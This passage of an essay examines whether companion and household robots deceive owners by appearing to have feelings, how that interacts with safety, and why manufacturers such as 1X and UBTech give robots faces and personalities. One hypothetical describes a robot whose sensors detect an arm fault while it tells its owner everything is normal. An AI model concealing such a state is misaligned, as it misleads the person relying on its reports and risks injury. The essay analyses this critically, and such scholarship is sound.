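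Bryson answers two objections to the fourth principle. Some roboticists argue that a companion robot needs deception to work, since a lonely person feels better only if the robot seems to care. Bryson treats this as a question for experiments. She doubts that deception is necessary, because people become deeply involved with characters in novels and with objects that plainly have no mind. If experiments showed that it was necessary, people could debate whether the benefit justified the deception. Other critics complain that the principle denies that robots could ever be more than ordinary machines. She replies that people will always have made any AI, and that if AI did change what a machine can be, telling users about the change would still satisfy the principle.

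Her answer about loneliness is a good defence of honest robots, but it weakens the hope that honesty will also make robots safer. If people can become attached to a machine without being deceived, a fully informed owner may still not want to reset it.

Bryson makes her wider case in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she explicitly excludes human beings. She argues that letting owners think their robots are persons would be wrong, because a robot may take limited time, money and attention that would otherwise go to human beings. She allows that the benefits could sometimes outweigh the harm, and that an isolated person might be better off for being too attached to a robot. At the institutional level, she warns that treating the machine as the responsible party lets its owners escape responsibility.

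She also recalls working in the mid-1990s on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. She was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. This is an anecdote about what people said when no one's safety was at stake, but it suggests that a human shape, and perhaps even a description of one, can prompt moral concern when the robot does nothing.

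Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, adds an argument about what robots should be rather than how they should seem. She argues that companies should not manufacture beings whose interests matter morally, because nobody should own such a being and anything companies manufacture will in practice have an owner. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she treats the moral standing of AI as something societies decide through the machines and ethical systems they construct, rather than a fact to be discovered. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

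The weakest step in Bryson's argument is the claim about ownership. Bryson regards ownership as a political and economic reality, which fairly describes the present but may not remain true. A society that came to believe some machines could suffer might forbid people to own them, much as it forbids people to own each other.

Her position also requires less plainness than its reputation suggests. The household assistant she imagines is a video character with a personality, which appears on whichever screen is nearest. To build machines that people owe nothing to, she suggests, among other things, backing up their minds and mass-producing their bodies. If the maker of the home robot had backed up its memory, the reset would not erase two years of shared history, and the owner would lose one of her main reasons to delay, even if the robot kept its face.

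### Undefined words and mixed duties

Collins (2017) argues in *Vulnerable users* that both halves of the fourth principle are fundamentally flawed because the drafters never defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". She thinks the principle is misleading about robots and about people's relationships with them.

Her criticism is strongest against the word "vulnerable". The owner of the home robot might be a healthy adult when she buys it and a lonely widow a year later, and loneliness tends to make people see more of a mind in things. The robot's designer cannot know whether to design for the healthy adult or the lonely widow. The safety argument also applies to people who aren't vulnerable, since nearly all the participants who left Nao switched on in the laboratory were university students.

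One response is to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree. Carli and Najjar argue in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* that people are so prone to anthropomorphism that trying to eliminate deception may be pointless, and that vulnerability could determine how much of it to allow. This makes the word's purpose clearer, but someone still has to decide who is vulnerable and how much. "Machine nature" is less vague, since the drafters' commentary explains it as what the robot really is and what its maker built it to do. Vague words also matter less in a document meant to start a debate than in one that a court has to apply.

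Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, broadly agrees with the principles but complains that they mix up legal and ethical duties. Readers may think that a rule the law already enforces is optional, and the drafters missed the chance to ask openly for more than the law requires. On the fourth principle, Müller points out that deceiving people is not usually illegal, but that sellers already have a legal obligation not to deceive customers for money. A company that advertised its robot as truly frightened of the dark might therefore be in legal trouble, while a university that let visitors believe the same thing without charging them would face only an ethical complaint.

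He also wonders why the principle singles out one kind of deception. He takes "machine nature" to mean that nobody should present a robot as anything else, such as a living being. He expects this kind of deception to be rare for the foreseeable future because robot hardware is not good enough.

That is probably true, but it doesn't address the drafters' main worry. An owner can know that she has bought a robot and still believe that it misses her when she is out. On the wider point, though, Müller has some support from Edwards, one of the drafters. In *I spy, with my little sensor*, Schafer and Edwards (2017) agree that misleading vulnerable users about a robot's nature is serious, but argue that other deceptive or misleading features deserve attention too. They are writing about how robots handle data, which has little to do with whether a robot looks alive.

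In Winfield's account, ethics comes first and regulation later. This partly answers the complaint about mixing ethical and legal duties, since a principle can reasonably begin as an ethical demand and become a legal one. Müller is still right that readers should know which kind a principle currently is.

### Can a machine deceive if nobody meant it to?

Suppose the home robot says it is afraid of the dark, as Nao did in the laboratory, when its owner reaches for the reset button. Suppose also that it has no feelings and that an employee wrote the line because it seemed charming. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has deceived the owner and, if so, whether the deception matters.

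Tom Sorell helped draft the principles, but in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), he and Draper later pointed out difficulties in interpreting three of the five. As Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) report in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sorell and Draper think that a robot deceives only if its maker intends people to believe it is a real human or animal, and that this is wrong only when the maker wants to manipulate people for the maker's own benefit. By that standard, the line about the dark isn't deceptive, because nobody mistakes the robot for a child. The standard seems too strict. Even if the company had written the line to stop customers from returning their robots, it would not count as deception, because owners would still know that they had a robot.

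Sharkey and Sharkey look instead at what the deceived person comes to believe. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it resembles one they cannot eat, though nobody designed it to fool them. Care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, and some residents take them for real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them. The toymakers didn't intend this either. In the same way, the owner has been deceived if she believes that her robot is frightened, whatever the writer of the line intended, but not if she winces and presses the button without believing it. The same line could therefore deceive one member of a household and not another.

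The maker may still be to blame. Sharkey and Sharkey cite Matthias's argument that the maker of a machine that says "I love you" may foresee a deception without intending it. They conclude that developers and sellers bear some responsibility for harmful false beliefs they should have foreseen. A company that sells a talking robot to families can easily foresee that a six-year-old will believe the robot is scared.

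### When such a deception is wrong

Sparrow took the strictest position in 2002. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, he argued that people who imagine a relationship with a robot deceive themselves and so violate a duty to see the world as it is, and that those who make robots to encourage such beliefs act unethically. Sparrow would therefore object to the frightened robot if its owner believed in its fear, even if it was harmless and she enjoyed comforting it. His view has the advantage of not depending on uncertain predictions. But it would presumably also condemn giving a robot seal to a distressed person with dementia, when the seal might be the only thing that calms them.

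In a later paper with a co-author, Sparrow argued that robots can never be genuine social partners. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, shows that if this strict view is right, every companion robot is deceptive, and someone could use the fourth principle to ban them all for vulnerable users. The drafters wrote warmly about robot toys, which shows that they did not intend such a ban.

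Sharkey and Sharkey judge a deception by its effects on individuals and society. They accept that some illusions are harmless fun and that robot pets can improve people's health. But they worry that a robot that seems to care may draw children or old people away from human company, lead them to confide in a device that passes on what they say, or give relatives an excuse to visit less. They also worry that people may give a robot work it cannot do because it seems to understand. For example, a robot minding a child who has a pair of scissors would have to tell whether the child was doing a craft project or trying to poke the toaster.

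On their view, the frightened robot's deception would be wrong if it left the owner with a dangerous arm in the house or her child too worried to sleep. This version of the objection therefore partly depends on the safety argument, because a missed reset is the kind of harm they would count. Only a view like Sparrow's condemns the deception regardless of its consequences.

They admit that some of the evidence is weak. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that raised children among robots and without human friends, so they rely on indirect evidence such as studies of neglected orphans. Those children suffered from a lack of human care, which is very different from owning a robot that acts afraid of the dark. Given this uncertainty, they suggest that makers should have to prove their case, as drug companies do, and that sensitive uses of robots should be prohibited until there is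 convincing evidence of benefit. They doubt that a robot's constant reminders that it is only a machine would prevent attachment, and fear that the reminders would spoil the comfort it gives.

### Danaher on feelings that seem real and cameras that stay hidden

*Robot Betrayal* distinguishes three kinds of deception that Danaher thinks critics have confused. In external state deception, a robot gives a false signal about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment. Danaher thinks the ordinary rules about lying cover this kind. In superficial state deception, a robot signals a feeling or ability that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. His example of hidden state deception, taken from Kaminsky and colleagues, is a robot that politely turns its eyes away while another camera keeps recording.

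The line about the dark seems to be superficial state deception, which Danaher argues is usually not deception at all. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a woman who wants to know whether her partner loves her has to go by what he does. Evidence about his body wouldn't override his behaviour either. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet act like anyone else, and we don't conclude that their feelings are fake. If behaviour is the best evidence of feeling in people, Danaher sees no good reason to dismiss it in robots. He calls this position ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence and leaves open what feelings are.

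It doesn't commit him to believing everything a robot says, because he requires behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete. Nor are painted eyes evidence that a robot can see. A robot that mentions the dark only when someone reaches for the button, but otherwise rolls into the unlit cellar without complaint, would fail his test. One that avoided the cellar, asked for a lamp and grew agitated at dusk would do much better.

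But a company could pass the test by programming the robot to show more fear. The more thorough the performance, the less it would count as deceptive, which seems the wrong way round. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) help to explain why in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*. A company can design an AI system to misreport its states, but nobody can train an animal to report happiness while it suffers, except perhaps a few mammals and birds that can learn to sign or speak. A dog's whimper is good evidence of pain partly because no company designed it to help sell a product. Danaher does insist on asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve, and the answer should lead an owner to give less weight to the robot's apparent fear.

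He objects most strongly to hidden state deception, which he calls betrayal. Following the philosopher Avishai Margalit, he contrasts "thin" relations, such as between buyer and seller, with "thick" ones, such as friendship, in which a shared history creates duties of loyalty. A company that markets a robot as a friend invites its owner into a thick relation. If the robot then spies on her for advertisers, this is worse than ordinary digital tracking, because its friendly manner encouraged her to be less careful around it.

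For Danaher, then, the line about the dark would become serious if it hid something, for instance if the company used it to keep the robot running and recording. An even clearer case would be if the robot's sensors had registered the fault in its arm and it told the owner that everything was normal. It would then be concealing a state that it really had, and someone could get hurt. A ban on faces would not prevent this kind of deception, which Danaher thinks is the worst, because a bare steel arm with a status light could conceal a fault just as well.

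### Do users knowingly play along?

Another reply to the charge of deception is that the owner knowingly takes part in the illusion. Sharkey and Sharkey report Coeckelbergh's comparison with a magic show, where the magician and the audience create the illusion together and the audience knows it is a trick. Prescott, who directs a company that develops companion robots, makes a similar point about films and plays. People can see a cartoon as both moving shapes and a story, and their emotional response may be authentic even though they have no false belief. Similarly, an owner who knows her robot is a machine might still tell it not to be silly when it acts frightened, and wish it goodnight before resetting it.

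Sharkey and Sharkey accept this for audiences who know something about robots, but think it less likely for very young children or older people with cognitive impairments. That seems right, and is a reason to judge a design by its likely audience.

It is harder to tell whether a competent adult is really playing. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that ordinary attitudes should return when the game ends, as when a viewer weeps over a film but does not change her plans for the next day. A safety notice telling owners to reset their robots would test this. An owner who has been playing along will stop and reset the robot, so one who cannot bring herself to do it was not entirely playing.

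In an earlier blog post, also titled *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel (2023) was fairly optimistic about the technology of the time. He thought users of the companion chatbot Replika loved it roughly as a child loves a teddy bear, and that people know to leave such things behind in a real emergency. He worried that a furry body, an expressive face and a long memory could change that without any great advance in AI. Horstmann's experiment can't settle the matter, because the people who left Nao on out of pity faced no emergency that would have interrupted the game.

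### Reactions that fit what the machine is

All these views concern whether a robot misleads people about itself. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors ask whether people's emotional reactions are appropriate, so a design can also be wrong for being too plain. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) proposed that AI systems should tend to provoke reactions that accurately reflect their moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. A car usually doesn't, so anyone who damages one wrongs the owner rather than the car.

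This policy supports muted design for a machine with no feelings. Schwitzgebel credits Bryson with this half of the policy. He doesn't mind people buying clothes for an interactive teddy bear, but he thinks its design should not tempt them to spend $4,000 on it, as they might on cancer treatment for a beloved dog.

The policy is stricter here than the fourth EPSRC principle. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a robot without feelings that has an expressive face and voice and a label that reads "I am not sentient". The label discloses what the robot is, so the design would largely satisfy the EPSRC principle. Schwitzgebel and Sebo still consider it flawed, because the user may believe the label and yet feel that the robot is sentient. They do not say that it must therefore be forbidden. They make an exception for fiction and role-play, and suggest that the state might allow such products for adults,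 with clear labels, while prohibiting their sale to children.

Under the same policy, it would be wrong to give a muted design to a machine that did have feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI with all the interests of an adult human whose maker houses it in a bland box with a text screen. It wants to live, but it can only display a message that deleting the program will cancel ongoing tasks, followed by "Continue? Y/N". They hope few people would kill a pleading child to raise their salary from $100,000 to $110,000, but many might press Y, even after being told that the box was a person.

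Under the policy, whether the robot should say it is afraid of the dark therefore depends on whether it is afraid. If it feels nothing, the line invites undeserved sympathy, unless it is part of a game. If it is afraid, its owner ought to know, and a maker who deleted the line to speed up resets would be hiding the fear from the one person who could help.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of risks, objects that the policy depends on someone being able to assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge that experts disagree, and propose that designs should reflect the disagreement. The more likely a system is to matter morally, the more features such as a face and a voice it might have. Schwitzgebel and Garza also recommended not building machines of unclear moral status, which would avoid the problem if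 companies complied.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Ladak and colleagues with 1,163 participants, in which a physical body and emotional expression were among the features that made people give an AI more moral consideration. A home robot would therefore attract more concern than the same software on a phone, even before its designer added any expression. Schwitzgebel and Sebo would let designers correct for such biases, for example by aiming for a slightly weaker reaction if people tend to feel too much for a machine.

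For today's robots, the policy supports restraint. When Schwitzgebel wrote in 2023, experts generally agreed that AI systems had no meaningful moral standing, and in 2025 he and Sebo wrote that systems with such standing might arrive soon or never. But the case for restraint depends on a judgement about what machines are like, so regulators would need to revisit any rule based on it as the machines changed. Schwitzgebel also warns that companies have reasons to err in both directions. A company that sells AI companions profits if customers feel too much for them, while a company whose AI workers could suffer would profit if the public felt nothing for them, which it could arrange cheaply by making them look like bland boxes.

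### Where honesty and safety come apart

The argument about deception can succeed even when the safety argument fails. Suppose a soft robot with no strong moving parts tells a care-home resident every evening that it loves her. Staff may never need to override it urgently, and no one would be injured if they were slow to switch it off. Sparrow would still object if she believed the robot, and Sharkey and Sharkey would object if her family took its apparent affection as a reason to stay away.

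A cue can also be unsafe without being deceptive. If an owner responds socially to her robot without believing that it has feelings, as Reeves and Nass would expect, then on most of these accounts nobody has deceived her. She may still hesitate to switch it off. If such hesitation is common enough and the machine is dangerous enough, safety would be a reason to remove an honest cue.

If a robot had real feelings, the two arguments would conflict. Honesty would favour a design that showed those feelings, while safety might favour one that hid them so that people would not hesitate. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider a maker who plays down a system's humanlike features to prevent harm, even though those features may accurately signal some moral status. They say this is arguably a kind of deception, and leave open whether it could be justified. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and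 “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, opposes the related solution of building artificial persons so devoted to human interests that they would willingly sacrifice themselves.

This conflict depends partly on what the button does. Stopping a robot's dangerous arm for an hour need not destroy anything the robot cares about, even if it has feelings, so its owner could see its fear and still press the button with a clear conscience. A factory reset that erased all the robot's memories would be much harder to justify, and the owner might be right to hesitate.

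## Why manufacturers make robots companionable

A friendly design may help manufacturers sell home robots. Sellers say that people accept lifelike robots into their homes more readily, forgive their failures, and keep using and paying for them. Customers buy companion robots for their lifelike design. Manufacturers' accounts are better evidence of why they chose a design than of whether it works.

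### Getting into the home and staying there

People who fear a robot are unlikely to buy one. Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot maker Apptronik, says that if people continue to fear robots, "they're not going to embrace the robots" (Jones, 2026, *Humanizing the machines*). Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, has two cameras for eyes and a screen instead of a mouth. The American delivery company DoorDash gave its delivery vehicle big round eyes, hoping to improve "human acceptance", and one of its executives wants people to accept robots as they accept dogs and cats (Ngo, 2026, *Robot makers use cute and humanlike designs to win user trust*).

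The Chinese company Fourier found in a test that robots taller than five feet six inches made people feel "physical pressure and intimidation", so it made its home "care-bot" four inches shorter than its other models. The test is some evidence for making robots smaller, though it comes from the seller. It is not evidence for giving the care-bot expressive eyes, which Fourier justifies by saying that eye contact matters when people communicate.

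The meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch gives better support, finding that human features made people like and trust social robots more. That makes the sellers' claim plausible, but liking a robot in a laboratory doesn't show that someone would pay $20,000 for one. The design studio Special Projects presents its work for the robot maker 1X on a page called *UI/UX for Future Hardware*, where it credits a warm design with "driving measurable market interest and adoption". The studio is advertising itself, and publicity or price could also explain any rise in interest.

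Grace Brown, who co-founded Andromeda Robotics, argues in *I'm a 25-year-old founder who loves robots* (2026) that people will forgive a robot's limitations if they trust it. She compares this to patients who, given two equally skilled nurses, forgive the one with the better bedside manner. She cites a survey in which 65 per cent of American consumers were interested in owning an advanced home robot and 85 per cent were at most moderately familiar with robotics, but neither figure measures whether people forgive robots they trust.

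Brown wants a robot to admit a mistake, apologise and explain in plain language what went wrong. The experiment in which Pepper began to interrupt and argue badly gives some reason to doubt this would work, since its mistakes made people trust it less whether or not it was expressive. But the experiment did not test her proposal, because Pepper defended its bad choices.

An owner's forgiveness of a robot's mistakes helps the seller but can be dangerous for her. If she forgives her robot for misfolding the laundry, the maker keeps a customer and nobody is hurt. If she is equally patient with an arm that closes too hard, she may put off resetting it. Brown's plain explanation would help in that case, because a robot that said "my grip is faulty and I need a reset" would give her a reason to act, while a charming apology with no explanation could make her more likely to wait.

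Makers also want people to keep their robots. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that customers could buy 1X's humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month. A subscriber would have to stay for about 40 months to pay as much as a buyer, so 1X has a strong interest in subscribers not getting bored. Neo remembers past conversations and adapts to its user, which gives subscribers a reason to stay.

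The price and the list of features do not show that companionship keeps people subscribing. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o does not show this either, because it provided no measure of how many people kept paying out of attachment.

Neo is also useful to 1X as a source of data. Eberhardt reports in *Inside the company building America's first mail-order servant robot* that 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, turned from factories to households because their many different tasks are good material for training AI. The first owners will help to train Neo. When 1X introduced an earlier version in February 2025, it said every engineering and design decision served the single goal of getting Neo into customers' homes as quickly as possible. An approachable robot could therefore be worth money to 1X even if its owner never became fond of it, as long as she let it into her home and gave it tasks.

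### A robot sold for its company

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH launched the U1, a life-size robot designed to imitate a human being as closely as possible. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that its skin reproduces pores, blood vessels and fingerprints. UBTECH (2026) says in its press release that the U1 series has 88 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can move) and that its lip movements stay within 20 milliseconds of its speech. The company also claims that its AI model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 per cent accuracy.

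The cheapest version, a half-body called the U1 Lite, costs 119,800 yuan. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils 'robot companion,' sparking debate* (2026) lists the most expensive, the male U1 Ultra, at 990,000 yuan and the female one at 880,000. The Lite can move its head, eyes and mouth, according to humanoid.guide's *UBTech prices U1 humanoid companion from about $17,600*, which adds that UBTech intends the U1 mainly for companionship and not for housework. UBTech would therefore have very little left to sell if it removed the Lite's face, voice and personality.

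UBTech reported 13,361 orders by the day of the launch. If all of them were for the Lite and every customer paid, they would be worth 1.6 billion yuan, or about $235 million. But Global Times reports that the chief executive described them as preorders, and customers may still back out. He also said that the prices left reasonable profit margins, though many people at the launch were surprised by how high the prices were. The company expects the U1's brand to become its "second growth engine", after its industrial robots. It cites projections that the Chinese market for such robots will grow from tens of billions of yuan in 2026 to about a trillion by 2036, but these are not evidence of demand, since UBTech is selling the robots.

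The orders do show that a business can attract customers by offering companionship. For that kind of business, an owner's attachment is an intended result. UBTech describes a memory system meant to create a "persistent digital life framework", and a "proactive care engine" that lets the robot speak without waiting for its owner to call it. Both are likely to deepen the attachment that would make a factory reset hard for the owner.

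UBTech plans to go further with 100 robots it will donate in 2026. Each will copy a particular person's face and voice and have its own long-term memory. If one developed a fault, its owner might have to erase something that looked and talked like a dead husband or an absent mother.

The company hopes to help children growing up apart from one or both parents, among others, but its sales terms allow only adults to buy or operate a U1. The donated robots may come with different terms, or an adult may operate them for a child. Either way, a child who lives with the robot would be exposed to its charm.

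Deception is a bigger concern than safety with the U1 Lite, because the robot moves little besides its face and is unlikely to crush anyone's hand. The safety argument applies more to a robot that is both good company and strong enough to do housework.

### A soft robot and a faceless one

Neo comes closer to that description. It stands five feet six inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can lift 154 pounds, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. 1X has tried to make it physically gentle, with a cushioned body, covered joints that cannot pinch and tendon-driven movements that use little energy. It wears a knitted suit and has round eyes and glowing "Emotive Ear Rings" that show, for example, its battery level and whether it is paying attention.

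1X chose not to make Neo realistic. Dar Sleeper, who leads product and design at the company, told Eberhardt that broad shoulders make people feel threatened and that a tapered waist looks "a little too sexy". His team aimed for a neutral, genderless robot that was "a little cartoonish". In Cool Hunting's *1X’s Dar Sleeper Wants the Future to Feel Familiar*, Sleeper recalls that Børnich kept returning to Baymax, the inflatable robot that comforts a grieving boy in a Disney film. Sleeper's own reference was his couch, which he describes as warm and easy to overlook.

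A designer who modelled a robot strictly on a couch would build something very different from a designer who modelled one strictly on Baymax. People don't worry about a couch's feelings when they throw it out. Neo has the couch's colours and texture, but 1X also lists a "Companion" feature, separate from its chores, that lets it tell jokes and stories and play games. Neo is therefore less realistic than the U1 without being plain.

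Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has no face. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla's website gave its purpose as "unsafe, repetitive, and boring" work, but Elon Musk, who runs the company, also talked about robots in homes as a "buddy". The first outside customers will be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs, and Tesla expects to deliver to them around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla does not yet have to appeal to families, so Optimus's lack of a face is weak evidence of how the company would design a robot for them.

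*特斯拉安卓App曝Optimus Gen 3渲染图* (2026), an October article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, described images found in Tesla's phone app that seemed to show the third version of its Optimus robot. The robot had a more compact body, with more of its machinery covered and flexible guards where the legs meet the trunk. The website that first reported on the images thought these changes made it look more like a consumer product. Tesla had not formally unveiled the robot, so its final appearance was unconfirmed.

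### Honest or creepy

Guy Hoffman, who studies human-robot interaction at Cornell University, told Jones that faceless robots like Tesla's have the most "honest" design. He considers added eyes inappropriate. He said a robot should be approachable in the way an elevator is, which people step into without expecting to die, but that it doesn't need to be cute.

Brown calls most of today's humanoids "militant, aggressively masculine, and plain creepy-looking", and her main example is also Optimus. She doubts that most people would feel comfortable sharing a room with it. She has a commercial interest in saying so, because Andromeda sells Abi, a humanoid designed to be an empathetic companion. But the journalist Key (2026), who has no robot to sell, also finds something "freakish" in Optimus and in Boston Dynamics' Atlas, and compares such machines to Cybermen. Neither Key nor Brown measures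 how many people agree.

Hoffman and Brown disagree less than they seem to. An elevator that frightened its passengers would fail Hoffman's test too, and most of Brown's essay is about how a robot behaves when it interrupts someone or makes a mistake. A small, quiet machine that waited its turn and explained its errors could give both of them much of what they want. They would still disagree about its eyes and about whether it should offer a hug, which Brown wanted from a robot during Melbourne's lockdown.

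Calling Optimus "honest" is also generous. In AlphaStreet's transcript of a 2025 call with investors, Musk said the third version would seem like "a person in a robot suit". If Brooks is right that a robot's appearance makes a promise, a human outline promises human abilities even without a face, but Tesla's engineers were still struggling with the hands in October 2026.

A customer also can't tell from a robot's face, whether plain or friendly, who is controlling it. 1X says on its product page that Neo works autonomously by default, but Eberhardt reported in spring 2026 that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset still had to operate it for most tasks. The customer would probably care more about a stranger watching through the robot's cameras than about the shape of its eyes.

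Boston Dynamics offers an alternative to both the blank face and the friendly one. Its robot Atlas, which works in car manufacturing and other industrial settings, has a flat, cylindrical head with a ring of light and no eyes. The head moves like a camera lens to show where the robot is looking and what it is about to do, which gives people nearby much of the information they would get from eyes. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on the robot's behaviour, told Jones that the company wanted to "remind people Atlas is a robot". Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* (2026) also presents Atlas's form as a signal that it is a machine and not a companion.

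### What the body is for

Manufacturers often defend humanoids by pointing out that the world is built for people. Key notes that humans can climb stairs, ladders and scaffolding, and that a small home has no room for one machine that cooks, another that irons and a third that gardens. 1X similarly argues for human movement, which lets Neo squat to pick things up and sit in a chair. Sleeper says most of Neo's shape came from engineering requirements. A fat arm, for instance, would not fit between the refrigerator and the wall to reach a socket.

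The argument for humanlike design is strongest for hands, because homes are full of handles, switches and tools that suit human fingers. In Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, 1X argues that roboticists spent seventy years working around the difficulty of making a hand. The company is trying to solve that problem instead.

Legs are easier to do without. Hoffman points out that forklifts don't have legs, and that a heavy wheeled base is better for lifting things in a warehouse. Memo, a household robot that Sunday Robotics designed to load dishwashers and fold socks, rolls on wheels. Wheels would work poorly in a house with stairs, but many people live in flats. Madeline Gannon, who designs interactions between robots and people, doubts the whole idea of a home humanoid. She told Eberhardt that people want clean dishes rather than a robot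 washing them, and that there are many ways to get dishes clean.

Designing a robot to be useful can also make it less humanlike. Atlas can turn its head, trunk and limbs all the way round, so it can pick up a car part, swivel and walk off "backwards" without taking steps to turn. Boston Dynamics says the design also saves time and money on parts, assembly and repair. An engineer who cared about nothing but the job would copy people only where that helped.

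None of these reasons requires a face. A robot needs cameras, and mounting them high gives it a good view, but it could have one camera or six. A voice is useful when the robot's owner has wet hands, but it only needs to report "dishwasher loaded", not tell jokes. Status lights serve a safety purpose, but they don't have to look like eyes or ears, as Atlas's ring of light shows. There is almost no practical reason to give a robot a personality unless its job is to keep someone company.

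A few products offer companionship but little physical help. The U1 Lite has a face and can hold a conversation, but it can do little else. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, imagines a Neo head on the mantelpiece that controls the devices in the house but can't climb the stairs or empty the dishwasher. If a head like that sells, people will be buying the face and voice for their own sake.

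So a maker's claim that its robot has to look human to work in a human home may justify the arms and perhaps the legs. The family's robot would tidy just as well without the jokes and the expressive face, though its maker might lose sales by removing them.

### If one company holds back

Suppose two makers compete for 100,000 buyers a year. If their robots are equally lifelike, or equally plain, each maker sells 50,000. If only one gives its robot a face and a personality, it sells 70,000 and the other sells 30,000. Each plain robot earns $1,000 in profit and each lifelike one earns $900, because the extra features cost money. With these invented figures, each maker earns $50 million a year if both robots are plain and $45 million if both are lifelike. If only one robot is lifelike, its maker earns $63 million and the other earns $30 million.

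| | Rival's robot is plain | Rival's robot is lifelike |
|---|---|---|
| **Own robot is plain** | $50 million | $30 million |
| **Own robot is lifelike** | $63 million | $45 million |

Each maker earns more by choosing the lifelike design, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and earn $45 million each, although each would have earned $50 million if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would be fragile, because either maker could gain $13 million by breaking it while the other kept it. A rule requiring both to hold back would leave each $5 million better off.

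The result assumes that lifelike robots only take customers from plain ones. Suppose instead that when both makers sell friendly robots, they also attract 30,000 households that would be too uneasy to have a plain one at home. Each maker then sells 65,000 robots and earns $58.5 million, more than the $50 million it would earn under the rule. The makers have no reason to want the rule, which would leave 30,000 households without a robot that might have helped them.

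Cardenas and Brown both describe this second situation, because they think people will not accept robots that frighten them. If they are right, regulators should expect little help from the industry. A common rule could still be justified, because neither calculation includes injuries or the deception of customers, but its supporters would have to show that preventing these harms was worth the lost sales.

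Makers of factory robots face little pressure to make them companionable. Boston Dynamics can leave the eyes off Atlas without losing business to a friendlier rival, because car manufacturers want a robot that moves parts. At the other end of the market, a rule against simulated affection would take away most of what UBTech is selling with the U1, and fairer competition would not make up for the loss. The argument that a common rule would get manufacturers out of the dilemma applies best to household robots like Neo, which have a job to do and whose charm is an extra that may sway a customer's choice.

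Such a rule would have to cover imported robots as well as local ones, or only domestic makers would lose customers. It might also push some people who want affection from a machine towards companion apps on their phones, which at least have no moving parts that could injure them.

### Whether buyers want lifelike robots

All of this assumes that lifelike robots sell better, but people's dislike of near-human faces is a reason to doubt it. Several companies already design their robots to avoid this reaction. Sunday Robotics wanted its robot Memo to be humanlike but not realistic enough to unsettle people, its marketing lead told Ngo. Fauna Robotics, which Amazon bought in March 2026, makes Sprout, a 107-centimetre robot with a head like a Wi-Fi modem, Lego-like hands and jaunty eyebrows. Weave's home robot, Isaac 1, does not look human and has removable fabric covers in colours such as sage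 and terracotta, according to ZURB's *The face was never the point*.

Public reactions to realistic robots have been mixed. The Chinese company DroidUp keeps the body of its humanoid, Moya, between 32 and 36 degrees Celsius so that it feels warm, and says that Moya's walk matches 92 per cent of human movement. Ngo reports that some people on Chinese social media were fascinated and others found its movements unsettling. People choose whether to comment online, so we can't tell from the comments which reaction is more common.

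UBTech could fill all its orders for the U1 even if almost everyone found the robot repellent. It has received 13,361 orders, fewer than one for every 6,700 of the more than 90 million adults it counts as living alone in China. Surveys and laboratory ratings measure the average person's reaction, but a company with an expensive product needs only a small, enthusiastic minority to buy it.

Neo's early customers are unusual in a different way. Sleeper describes them as mostly technology enthusiasts in their late twenties to mid-forties, with two incomes and no children. They might well have bought the first home humanoid whatever it looked like. Comparing Neo's sales with the U1's would not show whether appearance affects sales either, since the two robots differ in price, country and purpose. A maker could learn much more by selling the same robot at the same price with a choice of two heads,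 one with eyes and one without.

For now, the best clue to what makers believe will sell is what they choose to build. Apart from UBTech and DroidUp, most makers of household robots have chosen soft, rounded, plainly artificial designs, often with big eyes. If realism does repel most buyers, these makers will gain customers by avoiding it, and no rule is needed to make them do so. But buyers like cuteness, so a maker gains nothing by leaving it out. Ellie Sanoubari, a robot designer whom Ngo interviewed, attributes the appeal of big heads, big eyes and cute noises to "deeply seated biological responses". She adds that owners often "cutesify" robots that weren't designed to be cute, so customers might add eyes to a robot sold without them.

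## What laws and technical standards require

China's rules on emotional AI, the EU's AI Act and the companion-chatbot laws of twelve American states regulate what machines disclose about themselves and how they influence people. None of these laws limits how alive a robot may look, so a maker is free to give its home robot big eyes. Separate safety rules and standards cover the means of stopping a machine.

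### China's rules on emotional interaction

On 10 April 2026 five Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

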